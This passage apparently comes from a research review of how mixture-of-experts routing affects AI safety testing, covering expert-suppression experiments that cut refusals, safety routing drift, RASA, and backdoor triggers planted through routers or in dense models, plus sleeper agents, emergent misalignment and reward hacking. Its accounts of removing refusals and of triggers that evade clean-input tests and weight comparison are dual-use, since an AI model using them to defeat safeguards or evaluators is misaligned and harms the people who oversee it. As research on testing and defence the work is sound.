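Wang and colleagues compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, selected for the word "apple" in an everyday context and a coding context. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and much less in later ones. The result was similar for a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts.

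The mathematics of the router explains both the influence of context and its limits. Since the router's scores are Wx, any two tokens satisfy

$$\lVert Wx - Wx' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Tokens with similar lists must therefore get similar scores, as Wang and colleagues point out. The reverse doesn't follow, because two lists can differ greatly in ways that W ignores. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use this fact to split each list exactly into two parts:

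$$x = x_{\text{vis}} + x_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W x_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

Only the visible part of x can affect which experts the router chooses, though the chosen experts process the blind part too. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, x has 2,048 numbers and the router has 256 rows, so at least seven-eighths of the dimensions of x lie in the blind part.

Ye and colleagues looked in each part for the token's identity, language and position. In six models, all three were mainly in the blind part, and in the middle layers the visible part contained almost none of this information. So the routers in those layers depend on something other than the word itself. For example, 500 colons in Qwen3-30B-A3B took visibly different expert paths depending on whether they were in Python type annotations, introduced something or were in clock times. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens with identical paths through the middle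 layers included "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents.

These observations of routing don't show whether a different path changes what the model writes. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested this in *What MoE Routing Controls*. After a colon in Python code, Qwen3-30B-A3B normally writes a type such as "int" or "float". They raised the router scores of the experts that usually process colons in clock times and changed nothing else. Digits then made up 79% of the characters the model wrote, compared with 9% normally and 2% when they raised the scores of random experts instead.

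Paths associated with a topic had much less effect. Promoting the experts that usually process Chinese words about religion raised the probability that the next word would be an English religious word from 0.12% under random experts to 0.83%, but the text hardly changed. The intervention also gave the promoted expert about 96% of the weight in its layer, which is more than the router gives any expert unaided. A top-ranked expert normally gets 42%, and at that weight the effect was smaller but still present. A shift in routing between testing and use may therefore change the output a great deal or barely at all, and a routing log alone isn't enough to tell which.

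### Experts with many unrelated jobs

Researchers have mostly failed to find the coding or medical experts that one might expect if routing follows the task. Mixtral's developers looked for a relation between topics and experts and reported no obvious pattern. Mixtral may be unusual, because its experts probably began as copies of one dense network, which Wang and colleagues suggest is why they specialise only weakly. But more recent models don't have clear-cut specialists either.

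In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined what each expert responds to in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers down into features with recognisable meanings. For each expert in one deep layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its features would all fall into one group, while features picked at random would fall into about 17. The average was about 11 in both models, so the experts have some thematic unity, but not much; one responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

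Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. The training penalty on uneven expert use may also contribute. If a training batch covers only a few topics, the router can avoid the penalty only by spreading each topic over many experts. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test either directly.

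The study also gives further evidence that the word alone is a poor guide to routing. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict which passages contained tokens sent to a given expert. In gpt-oss-20b, predictions based on a list of the expert's 100 most common tokens scored 0.30 out of a possible 1, barely better than the 0.26 for answering "yes" every time. Predictions based on descriptions written from the features scored 0.49.

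These results are compatible with the 92.5% accuracy of Avinash's classifier because a signature combines evidence from many experts. Suppose that each of the 1,024 numbers in a signature differs between coding and story prompts by only a tenth of its standard deviation. One such number would identify the category correctly about 52% of the time, which is too weak a signal to call the corresponding expert a coding expert. If the 1,024 differences were independent, their combined separation would be √1024 × 0.1 = 3.2 standard deviations, enough for about 95% accuracy. Real experts aren't independent, so combining them would help less than this.

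A combination of experts can also be more specific than any one expert. If one expert handles recipes and code comments, and another in the next layer handles recipes and contracts, a token that passes through both is probably in a recipe. This is why Ye and colleagues prefer to interpret paths. But their evidence that a path has a single meaning is weaker than the colon example suggests. They compared groups of tokens formed from the visible part, the blind part and the whole list, and at least 95% of the groups from each passed an automated coherence check. The visible part stood out because its groups combined different words with a similar function, whereas the blind part's groups were mostly repetitions of one word.

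In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron, one of the small units that make up an expert, by how much it contributed to the output, taking account of the weight the router gave its expert. They then selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each of nine kinds of text, such as medical questions or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Much of this gap remained when they considered only tokens that occur in every kind of text, a control for vocabulary that Avinash's study lacks.

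So an expert can serve many subjects while using partly different neurons for each. Experts that hold more than their share of a subject's neurons also tend to receive more of its tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points as a group. These findings largely reconcile the two sides of the dispute, but they also make routing logs harder to use in testing. As with the tanh networks, the log could look the same in evaluation and deployment even if the computation differed, and any resulting change in failures would count as a within-module shift.

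### Language, reasoning and earlier choices

Translations allow a cleaner comparison than subject areas do, because the content stays the same. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran the same passages, in English and 12 other languages, through four models. The experts chosen for the other languages differed most from those chosen for English in the first and last layers, and least in the middle layers. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that the middle routers receive little information about language.

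The pattern depends on how well the model performs in the language. For Bambara, which all four models handle very badly, routing stayed far from the English routing even in the middle layers. An evaluation in English therefore tests many of the middle-layer experts that French prompts will activate in deployment, but fewer of those that Bambara prompts will.

Bandarkar and colleagues also looked for experts that ran much more often on other languages than on ordinary English text, and for those that did so on mathematics or medicine. With a threshold of 30 percentage points, no expert was in both groups. Lasy and colleagues would call this only a relative preference, since an expert that often runs on Spanish may have many other functions. The threshold also excludes most experts.

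Bandarkar and colleagues then nudged the middle-layer routers towards the experts used for mathematics in English while the models answered mathematics questions in other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Similar nudges outside the middle layers made performance worse. The gains are small, but they show that differences in routing between languages affect the answers.

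Routing also changes while a model works on a single request. Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026), in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 878 programs to translate from C++ into Python and recorded which experts it used for the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer. The reasoning used a broader range of experts than the answers did. Some experts ran mainly in one phase, but many ran in both. Sharma and colleagues didn't disable any of these experts to see whether the reasoning depended on them. The answers were Python code and the reasoning was presumably mostly prose, so part of the difference in routing may be the one Chen and Yao found between code and Wikipedia.

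A log that stops at the end of the prompt can miss such changes. Wang and colleagues gave a model called Ling-mini pairs of similar prompts, for example requests to explain the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. The two prompts in each pair used nearly identical experts. Once the model began to write, the routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing on the prompts didn't predict which pairs would diverge. In gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon used the same experts in the later layers until the model started its answer.

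The choices in different layers are linked as well, since each router works on what the earlier layers produced. In *Beyond the Previous Layer*, Li, Tahara and Sei (2026) tried to predict a router's scores from the experts chosen in earlier layers. For layer 12 of OLMoE, the choice in layer 11 explained 60% of the variation, and adding the ten layers before that raised the figure to 67%. In JetMoE, which has only 8 experts per layer, the previous layer explained 21% at layer 12, and the previous four explained 35%. These results don't prove that the early choices cause the later ones, since the same features of the text could be driving both. Either way, certain combinations of experts will be far more common than others, so an evaluator shouldn't test the layers one at a time as if they were separate switches.

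### Topic and situation

Comparisons of the same word in different contexts show that the surrounding text changes which experts run when it changes the word's meaning or function. The evidence that language affects routing is about as strong, because those comparisons used the same content in different languages. Routing also differs greatly between subject areas and between phases of work, but this evidence is weaker because most of the comparisons also change the vocabulary.

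For evaluation, the more important question is whether routers respond to the situation independently of the topic. A request for help with a contract has the same topic whether it comes from a worried tenant or a benchmark. Comparing harmful and harmless requests doesn't isolate the effect of the situation, because the requests differ in content.

The most relevant study, by Zhou and colleagues, compared multiple-choice questions with free-form tasks in the same broad category, such as medicine. Two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67% of their most important neurons on average, but samples in different formats shared only 35%. Multiple-choice questions are common in test suites and rare in ordinary conversation, so format can differ between testing and use even when the topic is similar. However, the two formats came from different datasets, so the questions also differed, and the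 neuron importance scores reflect activity inside the experts as well as the routers' choices.

Wang and colleagues did hold the question fixed, running solutions to 30 competition problems, written by 60 different models, through three MoE models. Solutions to the same problem written by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems written by one model. The way a solution is written apparently affects routing about as much as the problem does, at least when all the problems are competition mathematics.

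Format and style are only parts of a situation, and none of these studies keeps the request the same while varying who is asking, whether the tools are real or whether anyone will act on the answer. It would be simple to do this on an open model by putting identical requests into benchmark-like and customer-like settings of similar length and vocabulary, then comparing the signatures, including those for the replies. Until someone does, we won't know whether routers can distinguish tests from real use. Usage shift can occur even if nothing in the model distinguishes the two, because a test suite that differs from real use in subject, language or format can run a different mix of experts.

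## Whether safe behaviour depends on which experts run

Results from a test suite that runs a different mix of experts from real use will be misleading only if the choice of experts affects the behaviour being tested. Most of the evidence on safety concerns refusal, meaning whether a model declines a harmful request, because refusals are easy to count.

### Two hypotheses

The *localised hypothesis* is that a few experts produce most of a model's refusals, and perhaps a few others most of its honesty. The *distributed hypothesis* is that many experts each contribute a little to both behaviours, along with the attention steps and other parts of the model that run on every token.

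Researchers test these hypotheses by stopping the router from choosing certain experts, so that others run instead, and counting the refusals again. Suppose that a model has 1,000 experts and that 20 of them produce its refusals. Suppressing those 20 should remove nearly all refusals. Suppressing 20 at random should usually change nothing, because about two-thirds of random sets include none of the important experts. If refusal is instead spread evenly across all 1,000, any 20 experts account for about 2% of it, so the choice of 20 should hardly matter. A drop in refusals is therefore weak evidence that particular experts produce them, unless suppressing randomly chosen experts causes a smaller drop.

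Even with that comparison, the results can mislead. Suppressing one set of experts would have little effect if refusal is localised but has backups. Refusal could also be distributed but fragile, so that a slight disturbance turns a borderline refusal into an answer. A model that refuses only a third of harmful requests probably has many borderline cases.

The localised hypothesis is more worrying for testing. If it is correct, a modest shift in which experts run could remove most of a model's refusals, and a test suite that happened to run the experts responsible for refusal would not reveal this risk. The same shift would remove far fewer refusals if refusal were distributed across experts.

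### Small differences in routing

Mixtral has 8 experts in each of 32 layers, or 256 in total. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, May 2026) compared how often each expert ran on 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts. By a rough threshold, 216 ran about equally often on both, 22 ran more often on the harmless prompts, and 18 ran more often on the harmful ones. With so few prompts, some of those 40 differences could easily be due to chance or to the prompts' subjects.

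Siddiky then suppressed the five experts most strongly associated with harmless prompts and gave the model 100 harmful requests. "Restricted" responses, which refused or gave no meaningful help, fell from 24 to 14. A second experiment ranked experts by how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the router's weights for each expert (the gradient). Suppressing the top five reduced restricted responses from 34 to 22.

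The two falls are similar in size, but the evidence for the second is stronger. In the first experiment, 18 responses changed from restricted to unrestricted and 8 changed the other way. If suppression had no effect and changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. In the second experiment the split was 15 to 3, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The unmodified model also gave 24 restricted responses in one run and 34 in the other, a difference as large as the fall in the first experiment.

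Siddiky did not suppress random experts for comparison, so the experiments can't show that these five experts matter more than any other five. It is also odd that suppressing experts that run more on *harmless* prompts reduced refusals. On the simplest localised account, one would expect the experts responsible for refusing to run more on harmful prompts.

Routing may differ little between refusing and complying. *RASET* (2026) reports that, in three models, refusals and compliant replies to the same harmful prompt used nearly the same experts.

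### Frequent use and influence

As with the clusters of units in small networks, frequent use doesn't prove that an expert influences the response, and an expert that runs on only a few tokens might still change whether the response is safe.

In October 2026, Siddiky, Zhu and Dong tested this distinction on five models in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*. They ranked each model's experts once by how much more often they ran on harmful than on harmless prompts, and once by how much larger their gradients were on harmful prompts. Each ranking used 500 prompts of each kind. They then suppressed the top experts on each list, trying five different numbers of experts per model, and counted refusals on 100 new harmful prompts.

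Gradient ranking reduced refusals more than frequency ranking in 24 of the 25 comparisons, and more than the average of ten random selections in all 25. The gradient-ranked experts tended to lie deeper in the network, so Siddiky and colleagues ran a control that took as many experts from each layer as gradient ranking had, but chose them by frequency. The table gives each model's results at the setting where gradient ranking had its largest effect.

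| Model | Experts suppressed | Refusals, none suppressed | Refusals, chosen by gradient | Refusals, chosen by frequency in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 5 of 256 | 58 | 49 | 54 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 31 of 1,440 | 94 | 82 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 35 of 1,728 | 82 | 59 | 78 |
| OLMoE | 21 of 1,024 | 34 | 9 | 44 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 of 6,144 | 94 | 74 | 93 |

None of the models produced garbled text when experts were suppressed, so real answers had replaced the lost refusals. The 25 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse five models and overlapping sets of experts, but the pattern is consistent enough to show that how often an expert runs is a poor predictor of how much it affects refusal.

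The results do not fully fit either hypothesis. Refusal is not spread evenly, because it clearly matters which 2% of the experts are suppressed. But most refusals survived in four of the five models, and suppressing 11 experts in Mixtral had less effect than suppressing 5. OLMoE comes closest to what the localised hypothesis predicts, although it refused only 34 of the 100 requests before any suppression. It refused more often when random experts, or those ranked by frequency, were suppressed, which suggests that many of its responses were borderline.

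The gradient ranking works, which is a little surprising because it is based only on how well the model predicts the prompt, not the response. It may therefore miss experts that matter for refusing, in which case refusal is more localised than the table suggests. Suppressing a set of experts can show that they affect refusal, but if refusal persists, suppressing a different set might still remove it.

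### Expert number and size

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, June 2026) compared OLMoE and Mixtral with gpt-oss-20b. OLMoE has many small experts and Mixtral has a few large ones, which might explain some of the difference between the two.

| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Parameters per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 176 million |
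| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 25 million |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 6 million |

In gpt-oss and OLMoE, the router ranked a few experts first much more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, or the reverse. In Mixtral, the differences were spread over more of its experts. Marbut and colleagues suggest that when a model has only a few large experts, each has to do a variety of jobs, while in a model with many small ones, they can specialise.

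The explanation is plausible but must be incomplete. The contrast between the models shrank when Marbut and colleagues counted all the experts chosen for each token instead of only the first choice. In gpt-oss the fourth choice has nearly as much weight as the first, so first choices alone are a poor record of which experts ran. The number of experts per layer doesn't explain the October results either. Qwen1.5-MoE has 60 and OLMoE has 64, yet suppression removed at most 13% of refusals in Qwen1.5-MoE and 74% in OLMoE. The models also differ in their safety training, and separating its effect from that of expert size would require training models that are identical except for the size of their experts.

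Marbut and colleagues also looked for the refusal signal, a pattern in a model's internal numbers that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing the signal found in a whole layer made all three models answer most harmful requests. Removing a signal found in a single expert's output had 78% of that effect on average when the researchers could pick the expert from any layer, but only 54% when the expert had to be in the same layer as the original signal.

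The 78% figure may be weaker evidence for localisation than it seems, because all the experts in a layer read the same input and many may carry the same signal. In Mixtral and OLMoE, the experts identified as safety experts by their routing yielded no better signals than randomly chosen ones. They did better only in gpt-oss. Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal is distributed unevenly, which also fits the October results.

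Some of the signal bypasses the experts. At the original layer, the expert-based signals had 76% of the full effect when the model had no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation), but only 46% when a system prompt told it to be safe. Marbut and colleagues suspect that experts store the refusals a model learned in training while attention carries those that its instructions call for, although they haven't tested attention separately. If they are right, a model tested without a system prompt and deployed with one relies on partly different components to refuse in the two settings, even if its refusal rate stays the same.

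### SafeMoE, where the router supplies the safety

Researchers have to guess what the experts in these models learned. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) knew what the experts had learned in SafeMoE, the system they built in *Dialectics of Alignment*, because they trained each one on harmful answers about a single subject, such as cybercrime or economic crime. The experts are up to 18 adapters for Mistral-7B, a dense model. The team then froze the experts and trained only a router, on 800 answers that were safe but still informative. The router picks two experts for each token in each layer.

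GPT-4o judged whether each response to a harmful request was safe and rated the safe ones from 1 to 10 for how informative they were.

| System | Safe responses | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 17.4% | 5.6 |
| Unsafe experts, one at a time, no router | 2.8% | 7.5 |
| 4 unsafe experts with the router | 86.5% | 7.6 |
| 18 unsafe experts with the router | 90.8% | 8.1 |
| One large adapter trained on the safe and unsafe data together* | 9.5% | 5.8 |
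| 18 random, untrained experts with the router* | 80.7% | 1.1 |

\* Tested on four subjects only; the four-expert system scored 83.5% and 7.5 on the same test.

The router can only choose and weight the experts, so the rise from 2.8% to 90.8% comes from how it combines them. The last row complicates this a little, because a router trained on the same 800 answers also reached about 81% with experts that had learned nothing. Those responses were nearly worthless, but a useless response can easily count as safe. SafeMoE's responses are both safe and informative, which requires both the router and the knowledge in the experts.

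Hashemzadeh and colleagues then restricted the switching. When the system used one expert per token, the same one in every layer, 84% of responses were still safe. When it chose one expert based on the last token of the prompt and kept it for the whole response, the responses became unsafe. Each token passed through just one unsafe expert in both versions, so the safety must depend on switching experts during the response.

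SafeMoE therefore shows the problem with treating each expert, rather than a whole selection of experts, as a module. A weighted average of the experts' individual failure rates would predict that about 3% of SafeMoE's responses are safe, whatever the router did. That prediction is nearly 90 percentage points too low because the experts behave very differently together than they do alone. An evaluator who tested them one at a time would reject a system that is mostly safe, and in another system the same method could approve experts that are unsafe in combination.

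Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful knowledge stays intact in the experts and that anyone with access to the weights could bypass the router. SafeMoE is also an extreme case, since developers of ordinary MoE models train the experts and router together and don't deliberately make every expert unsafe. But Jiang, Huang and colleagues show in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* that changing the routing can turn safe outputs harmful in ordinary MoE models too.

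### Training that aligns the routing

If safety depends partly on routing, later training could damage it by changing the router's choices. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured this change as *safety routing drift*. For a harmful prompt, let p_i be the share of the router's weight that expert i received before the extra training and q_i its share afterwards. The drift is

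$$d = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero if the routing is unchanged and grows as the two sets of shares diverge. In three models, both drift and the share of unsafe responses rose during further training, even when the training data were harmless. That correlation is weak evidence about cause, because any two things that rise steadily during training will correlate.

Kim and colleagues also added a penalty on routing drift during training. After training on data that included harmful examples, OLMoE gave unsafe responses to 62% of harmful requests without the penalty and 5% with it. In five larger models, the penalty reduced the rate from 67–84% to 2–8%. The penalty protects safety, but perhaps not through routing alone. A router's scores depend on what the earlier layers compute, so training a model to keep those scores fixed also preserves much of its internal response to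 harmful prompts.

Ordinary safety training can create the opposite problem: the router learns to avoid unsafe experts, leaving them uncorrected. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, call this an *alignment shortcut*. Their alternative, RASA, finds the experts that run more on successful jailbreak prompts than on plain versions of the same requests, which the model refuses. It then alternates between two steps. The first trains only those experts to refuse, with the router frozen. The second freezes the experts and trains the router to route each jailbreak like the plain request.

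To check for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues recorded how the original OLMoE routed jailbreak prompts and made the retrained models use the same routing while processing them. With their own routing, both the ordinarily trained model and the RASA model gave harmless responses 99% to 100% of the time, so scoring only these responses would have made them look equally safe. With the original routing, the ordinarily trained model fell to between 54% and 61%, depending on the type of jailbreak, while RASA fell only to between 94% and 96%.

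This is the most direct evidence that a usage shift could undo safety training, since only the choice of experts changed and the model's weights stayed the same. The comparison favours RASA somewhat, because its training keeps routing close to the original, so restoring the original routing disturbs it less. The researchers also imposed the change artificially, and nobody has shown that ordinary use shifts routing in the same way. The original model scored between 10% and 47% on these jailbreaks, so ordinary training had also corrected some of the experts' behaviour.

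Liang and colleagues ran two more tests of whether the experts RASA selects are responsible for the improvement. Resetting those experts, 10% to 15% of each layer, to their original weights cut harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while resetting an equal number of random experts cut them only to 92%. That control is weaker than it looks, because RASA leaves most experts unchanged and resetting those does nothing. In the second, more informative test, moving only the repaired experts into the original model raised harmless responses from 10% to 74%, so changing a small share of the experts is enough to produce most of the improvement.

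Both tests concern safety behaviour that RASA itself put into particular experts, so they don't show that the model's original refusals were localised there. The studies also identified experts at different depths. At least 86% of the experts that RASA selected in OLMoE were in the first four of its 16 layers, whereas the gradient-ranked experts in the October study were, on average, about two-thirds of the way through the network. This may be because some experts detect harmful requests and others produce the refusal, a possibility that Marbut and colleagues raise in a different context.

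RASA's near-perfect scores also come from tests that use single prompts. On a fixed set of jailbreaks spread over several turns, the share of harmless responses fell to 68% in OLMoE and 76% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Liang and colleagues don't know whether the remaining failures come from routing around the repaired experts or from incomplete repairs.

### Honesty

None of these experiments tested honesty. After a change in routing, a model could keep refusing harmful requests but become more likely to make claims that contradict its own knowledge, and counting refusals wouldn't detect this. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) addresses a related property, whether a model's answers stick to the text it has been given. This differs from honesty because a model that faithfully repeats a false document may be making a claim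 it would otherwise deny.

Suppressing experts could test honesty much as it can test refusal. Researchers would need questions that a model reliably answers correctly and a reason for it to answer falsely, such as a user who plainly wants a different answer. They could then suppress different sets of experts and check whether the model gives more false answers under that pressure while still answering correctly without it. Checking the answers without pressure matters because suppressing an expert may remove knowledge, in which case a false answer would be a mistake rather than dishonesty.

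## Hidden behaviour that appears only on a trigger

Researchers weakened refusals in OLMoE and other models by changing the routing themselves. A feature of the input could also cause such a routing change, and a test suite without that feature would miss it.

A *trigger* is a feature of the input that switches on a behaviour that is otherwise absent. It can be as narrow as a fixed phrase or as broad as the model using tools rather than chatting. Signs that a conversation is a test could also act as a trigger.

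### Pseudo-alignment and ordinary failure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the related idea of *pseudo-alignment*. A trained system that searches for actions that score well on an internal objective is pseudo-aligned if that objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

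In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its rewards fit "reach a door" and "reach something red" equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, an agent with the intended objective goes to a door, while a pseudo-aligned agent goes to the red objects. Testing the agent on any number of mazes with red doors can't distinguish the two objectives. The researchers argue that when many objectives score well on the training data, most of them will be wrong.

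An agent that just bumps into walls in a new maze shows an ordinary failure on unfamiliar input. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this from goal misgeneralization, where the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, for example by avoiding obstacles on its way to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the system must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation. The distinction can be hard to apply because pursuing the wrong goal often makes a system perform badly too, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out.

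Triggers and pseudo-alignment can occur separately. Developers can install a harmless trigger on purpose, and a pseudo-aligned model may have no fixed trigger. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and cleans only because it thinks this destroys the dirt. It would stop cleaning if it learned that the dirt still existed, even in the same room.

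To show that a feature of the input triggers a behaviour, a researcher has to add and remove that feature while keeping everything else the same. The researcher also needs a control with an equally odd feature, because any strange string of words might disrupt a model's behaviour.

### A trigger that works through the router

*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a 2026 study of OLMoE, shows that a trigger can work by changing how a model uses its experts. The researchers froze every expert and adapted only the routers, so that a target behaviour would appear on inputs containing a trigger. The behaviour appeared on about 99.8% of triggered inputs across eight random seeds, and accuracy on clean inputs did not fall.

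The researchers then looked for the expert that ran unusually often on triggered inputs and suppressed it with a mask. Masking that expert's index in every layer reduced the target behaviour to about 23%. Experts with the same index in different layers are separate networks, so this mask removed 16 of the model's 1,024 experts. Matched placebo masks had little effect, so removing an arbitrary set of 16 experts would probably not have worked as well. Using single-layer masks and direct interventions on the experts' outputs, the researchers traced most of the effect to one expert in layer 2.

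The remaining 23% may arise because other experts carry part of the behaviour, or because the target output sometimes occurs for unrelated reasons. Either way, the effect is far more concentrated than refusal was in most of the models where researchers suppressed groups of experts.

In the model without the contaminating training, the same expert was already sensitive to the trigger but did not cause the target behaviour. Adapting the routers therefore gave an existing route a new effect on the output. This is possible with frozen experts because, as in SafeMoE, the behaviour also depends on how the routers combine the experts.

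An evaluator could easily miss this change. Tests on clean inputs would show the same accuracy as before, and comparing the experts with a trusted copy would show no difference. A log of which experts ran might not help much either, since the expert in layer 2 already responded to the trigger before it influenced the behaviour.

The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows that such a trigger is possible in one small model but doesn't show how often such triggers arise. They also use "pseudo-alignment" more loosely than Hubinger and colleagues. They present their result as an analogue that depends on the geometry of the routing rather than on a model having learned to pursue its own objective.

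### Triggers in dense models

A model can have triggered behaviour without having a router. The developers of Gaperon, a family of dense English and French language models, planted a harmless trigger during the main phase of training. The trigger, three Latin words, makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces how this works in the 8-billion-parameter version.

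The trigger worked 98.9% of the time. It still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, and 70% of the time when the words were reversed. A trigger can therefore be broader than the exact phrase used in training. As a control, Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the nine tokens that make up the words. The sequence soon stopped working as a trigger, so the switch to French was not just a reaction to strange input.

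To find the parts responsible, they corrupted the trigger with noise, which returned the output to English, and then copied in the activity of one part at a time from a run with the intact trigger. They measured each part's contribution by how much French this restored. About ten *attention heads* in the early layers, the parallel units that make up an attention step, assembled the trigger, and no single head contributed more than about 3%. The feed-forward network in the last layer contributed about 63%, by turning the signal into French words. In many of the layers between, a classifier that reliably recognised ordinary French classified the model's internal state as English, so a monitor looking for signs of French there would have missed the trigger.

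All these parts run on every token, but their activity changes with the input. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) offers evidence that this amounts to switching. Boix-Adsera trained small networks to imitate the middle feed-forward layer of three dense models. MoE imitations reproduced the layer's output more accurately than dense imitations with the same number of active neurons. They had no such advantage on random inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, so the hidden switching depends on the structure of the activity that real text produces. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and an accurate MoE imitation doesn't prove that the dense layer contains separate experts.

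Like the trigger in OLMoE, triggers in dense models can reuse parts the model already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for a language trigger and the ten that mattered most for the same language in ordinary text. In Gaperon models of three sizes, the two lists shared three to six heads, far more than chance would produce. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers also reuse existing parts.

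### Misalignment that depends on context

The best-known harmful triggers are those that researchers deliberately planted in "sleeper agent" models in 2024. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), these models behaved maliciously when a trigger was present, and in some conditions the behaviour survived further supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. That paper studies triggers that form as a by-product of other training.

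Dubiński and colleagues studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. For example, it might praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. To counter this, developers can mix good examples in with the bad ones, train on good examples afterwards, or add text to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. The researchers tested whether these remedies remove the misalignment or confine it to contexts that resemble the bad examples. The table shows how often models gave misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make money quickly.

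| Model and training data | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | A fishing trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
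| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Material for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The remedies help. After 10,000 harmless chats, even the cue produced few misaligned answers, and most of those came from two of the eight questions. But on the standard questions alone, several of these models would have looked almost completely safe. The cue also triggers a broad range of misbehaviour. A model whose bad training examples were all code could give a sexist answer to a question about gender roles framed as class material.

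Ordinary failure is an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o without the extra training gave no misaligned answers under the Python cue, and the model trained on fish recipes did as well as the original on a truthfulness test that didn't mention fish or the sea. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training changes a model's tendencies both in general and in particular contexts, and that the remedies mostly correct the general ones.

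The cues can be hard to guess. In one experiment, a small part of the training data gave answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the system prompt used in training told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested, the trained models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training prompt. They also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. An evaluator who chose test prompts by meaning would probably not try this opposite instruction. However, results varied widely between training runs, and a different training prompt produced a much narrower trigger.

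In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a broader trigger in a realistic reinforcement-learning pipeline. Their models had learned to *reward hack*, which means to score well on tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and had become misaligned more generally. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of the original effect remained on some *agentic* tasks, in which a model takes actions towards a goal. The 70% figure is the highest among several evaluations and is a share of the earlier effect, not the rate of bad behaviour.

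Of these cases, this one most resembles a gap between evaluation and deployment, because agentic work is a common use of current models. The safety training and the chat evaluations also covered the same kind of prompt, so the evaluations were poorly suited to finding what the training had missed.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping earlier often avoided it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that measured rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the scoring thresholds, and that the usual evaluations can count a loss of ability as misalignment. The large differences between results with and without a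 cue are more convincing than any single rate, because the same judges scored both conditions.

### Triggers that nobody planted

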